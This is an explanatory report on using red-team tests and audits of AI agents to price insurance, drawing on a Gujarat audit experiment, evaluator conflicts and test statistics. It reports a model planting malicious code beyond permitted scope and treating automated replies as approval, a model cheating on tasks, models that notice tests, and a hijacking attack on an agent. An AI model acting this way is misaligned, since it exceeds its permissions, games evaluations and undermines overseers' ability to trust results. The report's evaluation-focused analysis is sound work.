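Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required factories with a high potential for pollution to file a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the factory's air emissions and wastewater. On paper, the safeguards were strict. The state recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. The regulator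 could fine or close a polluting factory, or cut off its electricity.

A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and factories said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

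The sample was all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
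- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings, in unannounced visits that typically came about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some factories under the old system. The auditors there didn't know that such checks were possible, and the regulator never received the results.

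#### Effects on the reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). Suspiciously, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat checks, only 19% of factories were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, which would leave roughly 5% of readings false. It didn't remove the problem, since auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

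In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. An underwriter deciding whether to trust a red team may likewise learn more from its contract than from its reputation.

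#### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Duflo and colleagues believe the most extreme readings were genuine, but when they capped them, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

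Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. More accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was prepared to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off power over 70% of the time when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

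About three in ten factories in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the new system didn't change that. The researchers estimate that the system cost around $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of around $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

The experiment's main limitation is that it didn't test each change separately, so the researchers can't say how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, repeat checks or the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison wasn't randomised. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

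### What AI testing could copy

An insurer could set up something similar for the refund agent, though some parts would be easier to copy than others.

| Part of the reform | What an insurer could do | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | Keep a list of approved red teams and draw one for each applicant | Specialised tests may have only two or three qualified testers |
| Fixed fee from a pool | Collect a set fee from every applicant and pay the testers itself | The work varies with the system, and a rival insurer may ask for no test |
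| Repeat checks | Have a second team rerun a sample of the attacks | The agent changes, and its answers vary by chance |
| Pay for accuracy | Pay a bonus when the second team confirms the results | An open-ended attack has no agreed correct result |

Repeat checks need a saved copy of the agent, including its instructions and tools, because the airline may have changed the live version within ten days. They also need enough attempts to tell a real difference from chance. If the first team obtained two unearned refunds in 200 tries and the second team obtained five using the same attacks, chance could easily explain the difference. If the second team obtained 14, chance would be a poor explanation, and the insurer should ask the first team what it did.

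Checks needn't be very expensive. If the full test costs $25,000, a partial rerun costs $10,000, and the insurer reruns one test in five, the checks add an average of $2,000 per applicant. The airline can afford that, but it is half the small travel agency's annual premium.

Paying for accuracy is harder to transfer to red teaming. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. In red teaming, a second team may break the agent with a trick the first didn't think of, which doesn't show that the first was lenient. If the insurer cut the first team's pay for this, red teams would stick to standard attacks that others could reproduce. If it instead paid a bounty for every confirmed fault, they would have a reason to report one fault as five. Paying for accuracy therefore suits a standard set of attacks much better than an open-ended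 search.

An insurer that introduces only one part, such as central payment, also can't expect the 80% improvement. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the client. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win work. Without an adequate fee, even an assigned auditor might skip the measurements.

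The insurer would also have to act on the results, since the factories that cleaned up were the ones that faced severe penalties. If the airline's premium is the same after a bad report as after a good one, an honest tester will give the airline little extra reason to repair the agent.

### Evaluators' contracts and conflicts

AI evaluators have tried to protect their independence mainly through contracts and disclosure. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, developed AEF-1, a voluntary standard that calls for adequate testing time and covers conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparent methods and the protection of sensitive information.

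SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, says that in applying the standard it sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an evaluation, but never accepts money that depends on the result. It chooses its own methods and writes its own report. A developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but can't remove unfavourable findings. When SecureBio thinks its access was inadequate, it says so publicly. The airline's insurer could ask for the same terms in the red team's contract, which would let the tester publish independently even though the airline pays.

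These terms don't cover every tie. In 2026, SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has nearly the same board. The money goes to a separate division that looks for disease outbreaks and has its own leadership and budget. OpenAI had also paid for SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.5, which took place while the grant was still undecided. The evaluators nevertheless reported that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous biology question and then gave a closely related answer that served the same purpose. This is good evidence that the money didn't suppress a serious finding, but weaker evidence against a gradual drift towards leniency, which would show up in dozens of small judgements over several years.

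Personal ties are harder to remove. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, pointed out that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Miles Brundage, who now leads the auditing institute AVERI, previously led policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Research. An insurer that accepted only testers without such ties might get ones who knew too little to find the faults.

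Developers also keep considerable control over whether and when outsiders test their systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents the practices of the large developers that belong to the forum. It describes outside assessments as a complement to internal teams' work, for use "where appropriate". In most cases the developer presumably decides when they are appropriate.

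### AIUC's conflict of interest

AIUC, the startup that combines certification and insurance, has more roles than any other organisation in this market. It writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

Critics such as Zack Korman, whom the article cites, argue that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC could write requirements that its prospective customers can easily meet, or pass a doubtful agent to sell a policy. An auditor who was too strict might worry about losing clients and AIUC's accreditation, since the company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor. Auditors of SOC 2, an older security report for service companies, already compete for repeat business, and promises of "fast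 and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. By contrast, ISO 42001, the management standard, relies on certification bodies accredited by an outside authority.

Zeltser's article compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, whose ratings were too generous before the 2008 crisis partly because issuers paid for them.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. This argument is serious because a rating agency didn't have to repay investors when a bond failed, whereas an insurer has to pay when a certified agent causes a covered loss. Hartford's boiler inspectors had the same reason to be strict, since Hartford insured the boilers they inspected.

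#### Who pays when a certified agent fails

The reply depends on AIUC bearing the losses, but most of them probably fall on someone else. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, AIUC is a Lloyd's coverholder, a firm that an insurer in the Lloyd's market authorises to issue policies on its behalf. Its policies are on Beazley's paper, so Beazley is liable for customers' claims.

Suppose an agency like AIUC earns a 20% commission on a $100,000 premium, and the applicant pays for the test whether it passes or fails. The applicant's AI agent is riskier than it looks, with expected claims of $150,000 a year. If the agency passes it, the agency earns $20,000 and the insurer, after paying that commission, expects to lose $70,000. The agency would expect to lose money by passing the AI agent only if it had to bear more than about 13% of the claims.

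Contracts can narrow this gap. Some insurers pay agencies a bonus when claims stay low, or require them to bear part of the losses. An agency whose customers claim too often may also lose its authority to issue policies, which could end its business. But an agency receives its commission with the premium, while claims can take years to arrive, and a startup that needs to show investors growth may care more about this year's sales. How AIUC and Beazley divide losses doesn't appear to be public, so an outsider can't judge how strong the founders' argument is.

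Beazley has its own money at risk and can check AIUC's work. Its willingness to back the policies is some evidence that the tests are useful, though it may also be risking losses it can afford in a small market to gain early experience.

The founders' reply does not hold if the airline earns an AIUC-1 certificate and then buys its cover from another insurer, because AIUC then carries none of the risk. AIUC is paid by the company it assesses, as a credit-rating agency is, and would not have to pay claims if its assessment were too lenient. The other insurer would also be relying on a competitor's judgement.

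Joerg Proeve goes further in Insurance Thought Leadership, arguing that an evaluator who is also the insurer can't produce independent data "by definition". Such data isn't independent, but an insurer that tests a risk for its own use mainly needs an accurate answer. Independence matters more to others who may rely on the result, such as the airline's customers, other insurers and their reinsurers.

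### Remedies

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the one evaluators use most. If the report names who paid and what else the tester sells to the client, an underwriter can treat a good result more cautiously. But disclosure doesn't change anyone's incentives. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all knew that factories paid their auditors, and all agreed that the reports were unreliable. The regulator responded by giving the reports little more than a formal review.

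Rotating auditors also looks weak on this evidence, because Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent the false reports. An auditor who had to leave one factory still needed other clients, and a reputation for leniency helped attract them. Before the 2002 reform of US company audits, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation, but Congress didn't adopt it. With an AI agent, rotation would also discard what a tester had learned about the system. Brundage and colleagues propose a related rule for individuals, a waiting period before they move between an AI company and an auditor.

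Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening its founding members to provide the first money. Testers would no longer have to please any single company, because their fees would not depend on one client. But if the companies also decided together which testers got work, testers would have a reason to please all of them. In Gujarat, the researchers controlled both the money and the assignments, so a fund for AI testing would need someone other than the developers to control both.

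Accreditation can show that a tester is competent, and both Trout and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for AI auditors. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate groups, because Trout and another AIUC employee co-wrote the auditing proposal and Brundage co-wrote the insurance one. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and certificates and still filed false readings. Accreditation is likely to improve honesty only if the accrediting body checks testers' work and removes those who fail.

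Inspection is therefore the most promising remedy that leaves the company paying. Since the 2002 reform, the PCAOB, a US nonprofit, has inspected and disciplined the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. They also suggest that AI companies, investors and insurers fund public assessments of auditors' quality. Inspection resembles Gujarat's repeat checks, though an inspector who only reads a red team's files would learn less than one who reruns some of its attacks.

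An insurer could choose the tester at random from an approved list, pay the tester directly and rerun some of the attacks, without waiting for a national body. The airline would still bear the cost through its fee or premium, but it would no longer choose the tester.

### Pledges and laws

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in which they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. NPR describes the accord's steps as voluntary and says it signaled that the government planned no regulation for now. Because the word "independent" leaves most terms of the arrangement open, a signatory could probably keep this promise with a tester that it chose, paid and limited to a narrow scope.

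Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced the first "embedded" outside evaluation, which would give staff from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement. Embedding could solve much of the access problem, because an evaluator inside the company can see internal records and ask staff what happened.

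But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses, so it gains from Anthropic's commercial success while evaluating its safety. NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't mention this possible conflict, and Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's questions. Accenture's staff will also spend their days among the people whose work they assess, the kind of close involvement the psychologists warned about. An underwriter who receives such an evaluation should ask whether Accenture can publish a critical finding without Anthropic's consent, and whether the evaluators' pay depends on the wider business relationship.

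NPR reported at the time that no law required outside evaluations or specified how thorough they should be, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends them for large developers. The first claim may be too broad, because Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of large AI developers.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. As drafted that year, AB 1405 would require them to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. A register would help an insurer check who a tester is but wouldn't show whether the tester's results are accurate. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage.

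That defence would make a certificate much more valuable to developers, which would increase the pressure on certifiers to be lenient. It could also give insurers less reason to care whether the certifier was strict, because an insurer pays less when a certificate blocks a lawsuit, even if the certified agent is unsafe.

If a law only required the airline to file an outside audit every year, the airline could still choose and pay the auditor. Gujarat had this arrangement before the experiment, when audits were compulsory and 29% of the readings falsely showed compliance.

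## What a red team result can and cannot show about future losses

An insurer that chooses the red team, pays it directly and reruns some of its attacks may still not know what the refund agent will cost next year. Even an honest report covers only a few hundred or a few thousand attempts on one version of the agent. The insurer has to use those attempts to estimate how the agent will behave in a year of conversations with strangers, and then what claims will result.

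### Finding a flaw and finding nothing

In July 2025, a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. After more analysis, the team combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

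That result proves the attack was possible, since one success is enough if someone can reproduce it. The 50% is the chance that a skilled attacker who already knows the method will succeed. An insurer can't learn from this figure how many people would discover the method, how many would use it, or what they would steal.

Suppose testers find a trick that, half the time, makes the airline's agent pay a stranger $500. If ten fraudsters a year each try it once, the expected loss is $2,500. If somebody posts the trick on a forum and 4,000 people each try it once, the expected loss is $1 million. The red team report would be the same in both cases, and the underwriter can insist on a repair in either.

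A report with no critical findings is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the tested agent is secure or that the testers had only two days and a small budget. If CAISI's team had stopped after its first look, it would have reported two harmless flaws. Effort also matters when testers use AI to attack. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that AI agents' measured capability changes when testers raise the limit on the computing power the agents may use.

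### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers put the agent through 5,000 conversations and it handles all of them correctly. Assume for now that the conversations are a random sample of what passengers will ask and that the results are independent. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^5,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/5,000, or 0.06% (the 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20). This rate is the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty.

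If the agent has 2,000,000 conversations a year, 1,200 failures a year would therefore still be consistent with the clean test. At the $2,000 per incident used in the premium example, those failures would cost $2.4 million.

| Clean conversations | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate | Annual loss at $2,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.6% | 12,000 | $24 million |
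| 5,000 | 0.06% | 1,200 | $2.4 million |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 120 | $240,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 20 | $40,000 |

The premium example used a failure rate of one in 100,000 conversations, and supporting that rate takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure. AIUC reportedly runs about 5,000 trials per agent. The 5,835 tests behind the ElevenLabs policy covered 14 kinds of risk, an average of 417 tests each. Even if the agents had passed every test for one kind of risk, and those tests had been a fair sample, the upper bound on that failure rate would be about 0.7%.

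The agent's true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, so the bound isn't a forecast. An agent that fails once in 100,000 conversations would pass the 5,000-conversation test 95% of the time, but one that fails ten times as often would still pass 61% of the time. If an underwriter thought these two failure rates equally likely before the test, a clean result should leave her with odds of only about three to two in favour of the lower one.

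A larger test can reject agents that meet the insurer's standard. If the standard is one failure per 100,000 conversations, an agent that just meets it will average three failures in a test of 300,000. An insurer that required no failures would reject about 95% of such agents. To pass three times out of four, an agent would need a failure rate about ten times lower than the standard. The insurer could allow one failure, but the test would then need about 474,000 conversations to support the same bound on the failure rate.

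Hard limits in ordinary software can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a program fails at most once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure. It then considers proving mathematically that the program can't fail on most inputs and testing only a sample of the rest. The airline can't prove much about a language model, but it can control the payment system. Suppose that system lets the agent pay refunds in only 1% of conversations. A failure rate below one in 1,000 in those conversations would keep wrong payments below one in 100,000 overall, and testers could support that rate with 3,000 refund conversations without a failure. This works only for losses that the payment system blocks, and the agent could still invent a discount in any conversation.

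#### When one failure matters more than none

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from the research lab of the security company APIsec, works out whether a clean test or a single failure is stronger evidence. It compares a system with one that fails half as often, using 520 test prompts.

If the riskier system fails once in 100 prompts, a clean test divides the odds that the insurer has the riskier system by almost 14. A single failure also lowers those odds, because the riskier system would have failed about five times. If the riskier system fails once in 1,000 prompts, a clean test lowers the odds by only 23%, while a single failure raises them by 54%. At one in 100,000, a clean test barely changes the odds, while a single failure nearly doubles them.

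A clean red team report can be good evidence about common mistakes, such as misquoted fares, but it is weak evidence about rare frauds. Kaur checked eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for frequent kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### Why red team attempts don't fit the calculation

Even the figure of 1,200 failures doesn't strictly apply to a red team's results, because its attempts are neither independent nor representative.

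A red team that fails with one trick usually tries a variation of it. Suppose its 5,000 attempts consist of 50 tricks, each worded in 100 ways, and the agent reacts the same way to every wording of a trick. The team has then run only 50 separate trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 6%, or 120,000 failures a year. Most real tests probably fall somewhere between 50 and 5,000 separate trials, but the report may not include enough detail to tell where.

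In AI agents, each step depends on the previous ones, and several safeguards may rely on the same underlying model. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that both features violate the assumption of independence. If the airline uses the same model to write replies and to check them, an email that causes a bad reply may well also cause the check to miss it.

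Repeating each attack helps testers account for chance variation in a model's answers, but it gives no information about attacks that nobody tried. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times with different random settings on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model. A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 about 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs did so 95% of the time. A tester who tries each attack only once will therefore misjudge some of them.

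The attempts are also unrepresentative, because a red team picks attacks it thinks might work. Suppose it obtains an unearned refund in 14 of 200 attempts, or 7%. If one in 10,000 of the airline's conversations is hostile, the agent faces 200 attacks a year and, at that rate, pays out on 14 of them. If one in 1,000 is hostile, it pays out on 140. The testers can't estimate the hostile share from their own attempts. Real fraudsters would also repeat a trick that worked instead of trying many different ones as testers do, so the true success rate could be well above 7%.

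Some researchers try to estimate rare failures from small tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether the model passed. They then use the highest probabilities in the test to predict the highest in a larger set of queries. Suppose one query in a million has a better than even chance of producing a harmful answer. The probability that at least one such query turns up among 2,000,000 is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^2,000,000, or about 86%.

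These methods could help insurers with ordinary errors, especially if the airline can supply last year's conversations as test material. They are less useful against fraud. The 2025 research assumed that queries after deployment come from the same source as the test queries, whereas fraudsters look for queries that nobody has tested. The research also covered only deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, though its methods may work for larger ones.

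### The tested system and the insured one

In September 2026, AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a test that an underwriter could easily mistake for a forecast. OpenAI's model was placed in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 29% of runs, it tried to plant malicious code in outside software, which the exercise did not permit. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios.

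The testers had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, because they wanted to see how the model itself behaved. They think the filters would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, so the rate for the released product is unknown but presumably lower. To estimate frequency, an insurer would need results for the configuration the policyholder runs.

The scenarios weren't typical, because an AI model wrote 100 of them with guidance on what was likely to provoke the behaviour. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often, the testers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Even if the runs were independent, there were so few that the true rate after the change could be anywhere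 from about 2% to 20%. Some runs ended because the model had used up its budget, so the original rates might have been higher in a longer test.

The airline should worry most about how Astra dealt with approvals. In the ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and always got the same automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs, it treated that reply as permission. Even without a failure rate, an underwriter could ask whether the refund agent's approval system ever sends automatic acknowledgements, and whether the payment system can distinguish them from real approvals.

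OpenAI had meanwhile run Astra on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its staff's own coding work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, published by Socket, reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, against 73 for Sol. That is roughly one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol, too large a difference to be due to chance. Astra may well behave better than Sol in ordinary work but worse in difficult exercises where there is a temptation to misbehave. The ordinary-work result is probably the better guide to the refund agent's everyday errors, though the tasks involved no passengers or refunds. Astra also had more flags than Sol for searching for login details, despite having fewer overall, so an insurer that looks only at the total could miss the kind of fault it cares about.

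#### Models that notice the test

Astra often wrote that parts of its surroundings looked simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues think this may have made it misbehave more often. But they are cautious about taking the model's reasoning at face value, because some of the errors it pointed to weren't there. It once dismissed a string as fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, when it had 64.

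For an insurer, the more worrying case is a model that behaves better when it suspects a test, because its clean report will look too good. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching. More trials won't necessarily help. If a model recognises a test and follows one cautious policy throughout, 5,000 trials may reveal little beyond that policy, a point Kaur also makes mathematically.

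METR, the evaluation nonprofit, wrote in June that it found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults, because OpenAI had detected and reported them. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer, since they might have learned to hide their faults. An underwriter can compare a clean test with the records of the agent's real conversations and ask about any differences. But she can't automatically distrust a clean test, because then no result would ever count in an applicant's favour.

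### What counts as a failure

Two evaluators can also get very different results from the same runs if they score them differently. In its June post, METR (2026) estimated Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes in half its attempts. This was difficult because Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by finding hidden answers instead of doing the work.

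The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% range of 13 to 11,400 hours. The range was so wide because the exclusion left no results for some of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

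A red team also has to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose the refund agent pays an unearned refund in 14 of 200 attempts and promises one in another 26, but the payment system blocks those 26. The failure rate is 7% if only payments count and 20% if promises also count. An insurer that covers only stolen money would use the first figure. But if the airline has to honour what its agent promises, as Air Canada did, the second may be closer to the share of attempts that would cause a loss. Kaur notes that a stricter scoring rule raises the measured rate without any change in the model. The tester should therefore report a separate count for each kind of outcome, so that the underwriter can use the ones the policy covers.

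### How long a result stays valid

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want findings, like certificates, to expire when the conditions behind them change. They would reserve periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, and use automated checks for things that change quickly, such as settings. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review.

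A result can also go out of date when only the attackers have changed. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A company that had used Sol to test such a network in the summer would have received a clean report, but a newer model could have broken into the same network a few months later.

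Breaking in was also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. But the models ran without their usual safeguards and faced no human defenders. A configuration error in the network's router also gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. His agency nevertheless advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

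Nobody knows how quickly a typical red team report goes out of date, but the rate matters for a one-year policy. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month of a change that would overturn the report's main conclusion. The chance that the conclusion still holds is then 53% after six months and 28% after a year. The airline and its insurer could agree to require a retest after a published attack on a similar agent or the release of a much stronger public model, as well as after changes to the agent itself.

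### Gallagher Re's objection and the replies

Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argued in June 2026 that current methods of evaluating AI models were not designed for underwriting and are unfit for it. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes Ed Pocock, the broker's global head of cyber security, as saying that benchmarks indicate what a model can do under controlled conditions. Insurers need to know how models fail, how often, and whether many would fail together.

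Benchmarks score models on fixed tasks, and leading models now do so well on some of them that their scores hardly differ. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) cites a model that scores about 95% on a test of advanced science. Gallagher Re adds that developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. It is also concerned that aiming for high scores on the same benchmarks makes models more alike, and so more likely to fail in the same way.

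These are good reasons not to price the airline's policy on its model's science score, but they aren't objections to red teaming itself. Gallagher Re wants tests that use realistic inputs and hostile conditions and continue as models change. But red teams do share two of the limits it describes. They can't cover the practically infinite range of things people might say to an agent, and testing one system can't show whether many policyholders' systems would fail at once.

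Gallagher Re's other concern is restricted models. Anthropic released Mythos only to a vetted group of partners because of its reported ability to find and exploit software flaws. Pocock argues that insurers can't meaningfully price a model that nobody independent can evaluate, and will charge extra for the uncertainty. That seems too strong for Mythos, since AISI did evaluate it. The airline doesn't run Mythos, so its insurer's main concern is that attackers might obtain it. Restricting access may not reduce the risk of an attack much, because AISI found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well on the same cyber tests. Pocock's argument is stronger for an insurer that covers one of the vetted partners and can't arrange its own test of the model.

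Even an imperfect test can help an insurer rank applicants. According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re accepts that benchmarks may be useful for comparing models under controlled conditions. An underwriter who can identify the weakest fifth of applicants can refuse them or ask for repairs without knowing any applicant's true failure rate.

A test can rank systems only if it gives different results for good and bad ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. If a red team would break a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, one failed attempt makes the odds that the system is strong nine times higher. A fixed set of prompts, aimed at a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, would need about 4,400 clean results to raise the odds as much. But if the team would break both kinds of system 90% of the time, the result doesn't help the underwriter tell whether the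 system is weak or strong.

AISI's red-teaming results suggest that how long testers take to bypass a system's safeguards is a better measure than whether they succeed. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that every system AISI had tested by December 2025 could be bypassed in some way, so a yes-or-no result would not have distinguished between them. But the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safety rules across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. For the refund agent, the underwriter could ask how many hours of skilled work it took to get the first unearned refund.

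A red team can expose a severe failure, such as an agent that would keep paying refunds all night, before it appears in any claims record.

### From a test result to a portfolio loss

Kaur borrows a rule from medicine, where researchers may use a proxy for an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. Doctors can use blood pressure as a proxy for stroke risk because long-term studies have linked the two. A red team score is a proxy for insurance claims, but no public study has linked such scores to claims.

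Joerg Proeve, in Insurance Thought Leadership, describes the missing evidence as a chain. An insurer needs an observable feature of an AI system that correlates with how often losses happen, can be translated into how much they cost, and can be modeled across all the insurer's policies. Any of these conditions could fail even if the others were met.

| Link | How it could fail | Data that would establish it |
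| --- | --- | --- |
| Test result to incidents | Attackers use other methods, or never come | The same tests on many agents, followed by incidents per conversation for each version |
| Incidents to claims | Staff recover the money, the loss is below the deductible or the policy excludes it | Incident logs matched to claims, including those the insurer refused |
| Claims to cost | Few cases have finished, and legal fees may exceed the original loss | Closed claims with their final costs |
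| Single policies to the portfolio | Many policyholders depend on the same model or supplier | Each policyholder's model, version and suppliers, with estimates of how failures would spread |

An agent that does worse in a red team test may not cause more insurance claims. Suppose an airline's AI agent faces 200 attacks a year and pays an unearned refund of $400 in 7% of them, or 14 refunds. If staff recover half of the money, the airline loses $2,800, which is below a $5,000 deductible even if all the refunds count as one loss. A rival's agent that pays refunds in 1% of the same attacks would pay two. Neither airline would have a claim, although the first agent failed seven times as often in the test.

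Insurers also face accumulation risk, the risk that many policies produce claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 2% chance a year of a $500,000 loss. It expects 20 claims and $10 million in losses. If the agents fail independently, it will have more than 31 claims in fewer than one year in a hundred. But if they all share a model and one trick works on every agent, the insurer faces a 2% chance of 1,000 claims and $500 million in losses, and a 98% chance of no claims. Its expected loss is still $10 million, and the red team reports on the individual agents could be the same in both cases.

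With permission, testers could try a successful attack on other policyholders' agents. If a trick that worked on the airline's agent also worked on 45 of 50 others, the insurer would know to limit how many such agents it covered, or to buy more reinsurance. The insurer would also need to consider failures that involve no attack. Rosanes reports that a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider caused estimated losses of $5 billion to $15 billion, which Munich Re cited as evidence of the danger of relying on a few shared suppliers.

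No single insurer is likely to collect enough data. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents from public sources and policyholders, with common categories so that insurers can combine their records. They also want insurers to encourage or require a structured technical investigation before settling a major claim, and governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents. For less serious incidents, they suggest a voluntary, anonymised reporting scheme modelled on NASA's for aviation. They cite the Closed Claims Project as a precedent for pooling claims. It used medical malpractice data to improve practice and, in their account, helped to reduce deaths sharply.

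Insurers may hesitate to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Trout and colleagues reply that the advantage won't last, because AI changes so quickly.

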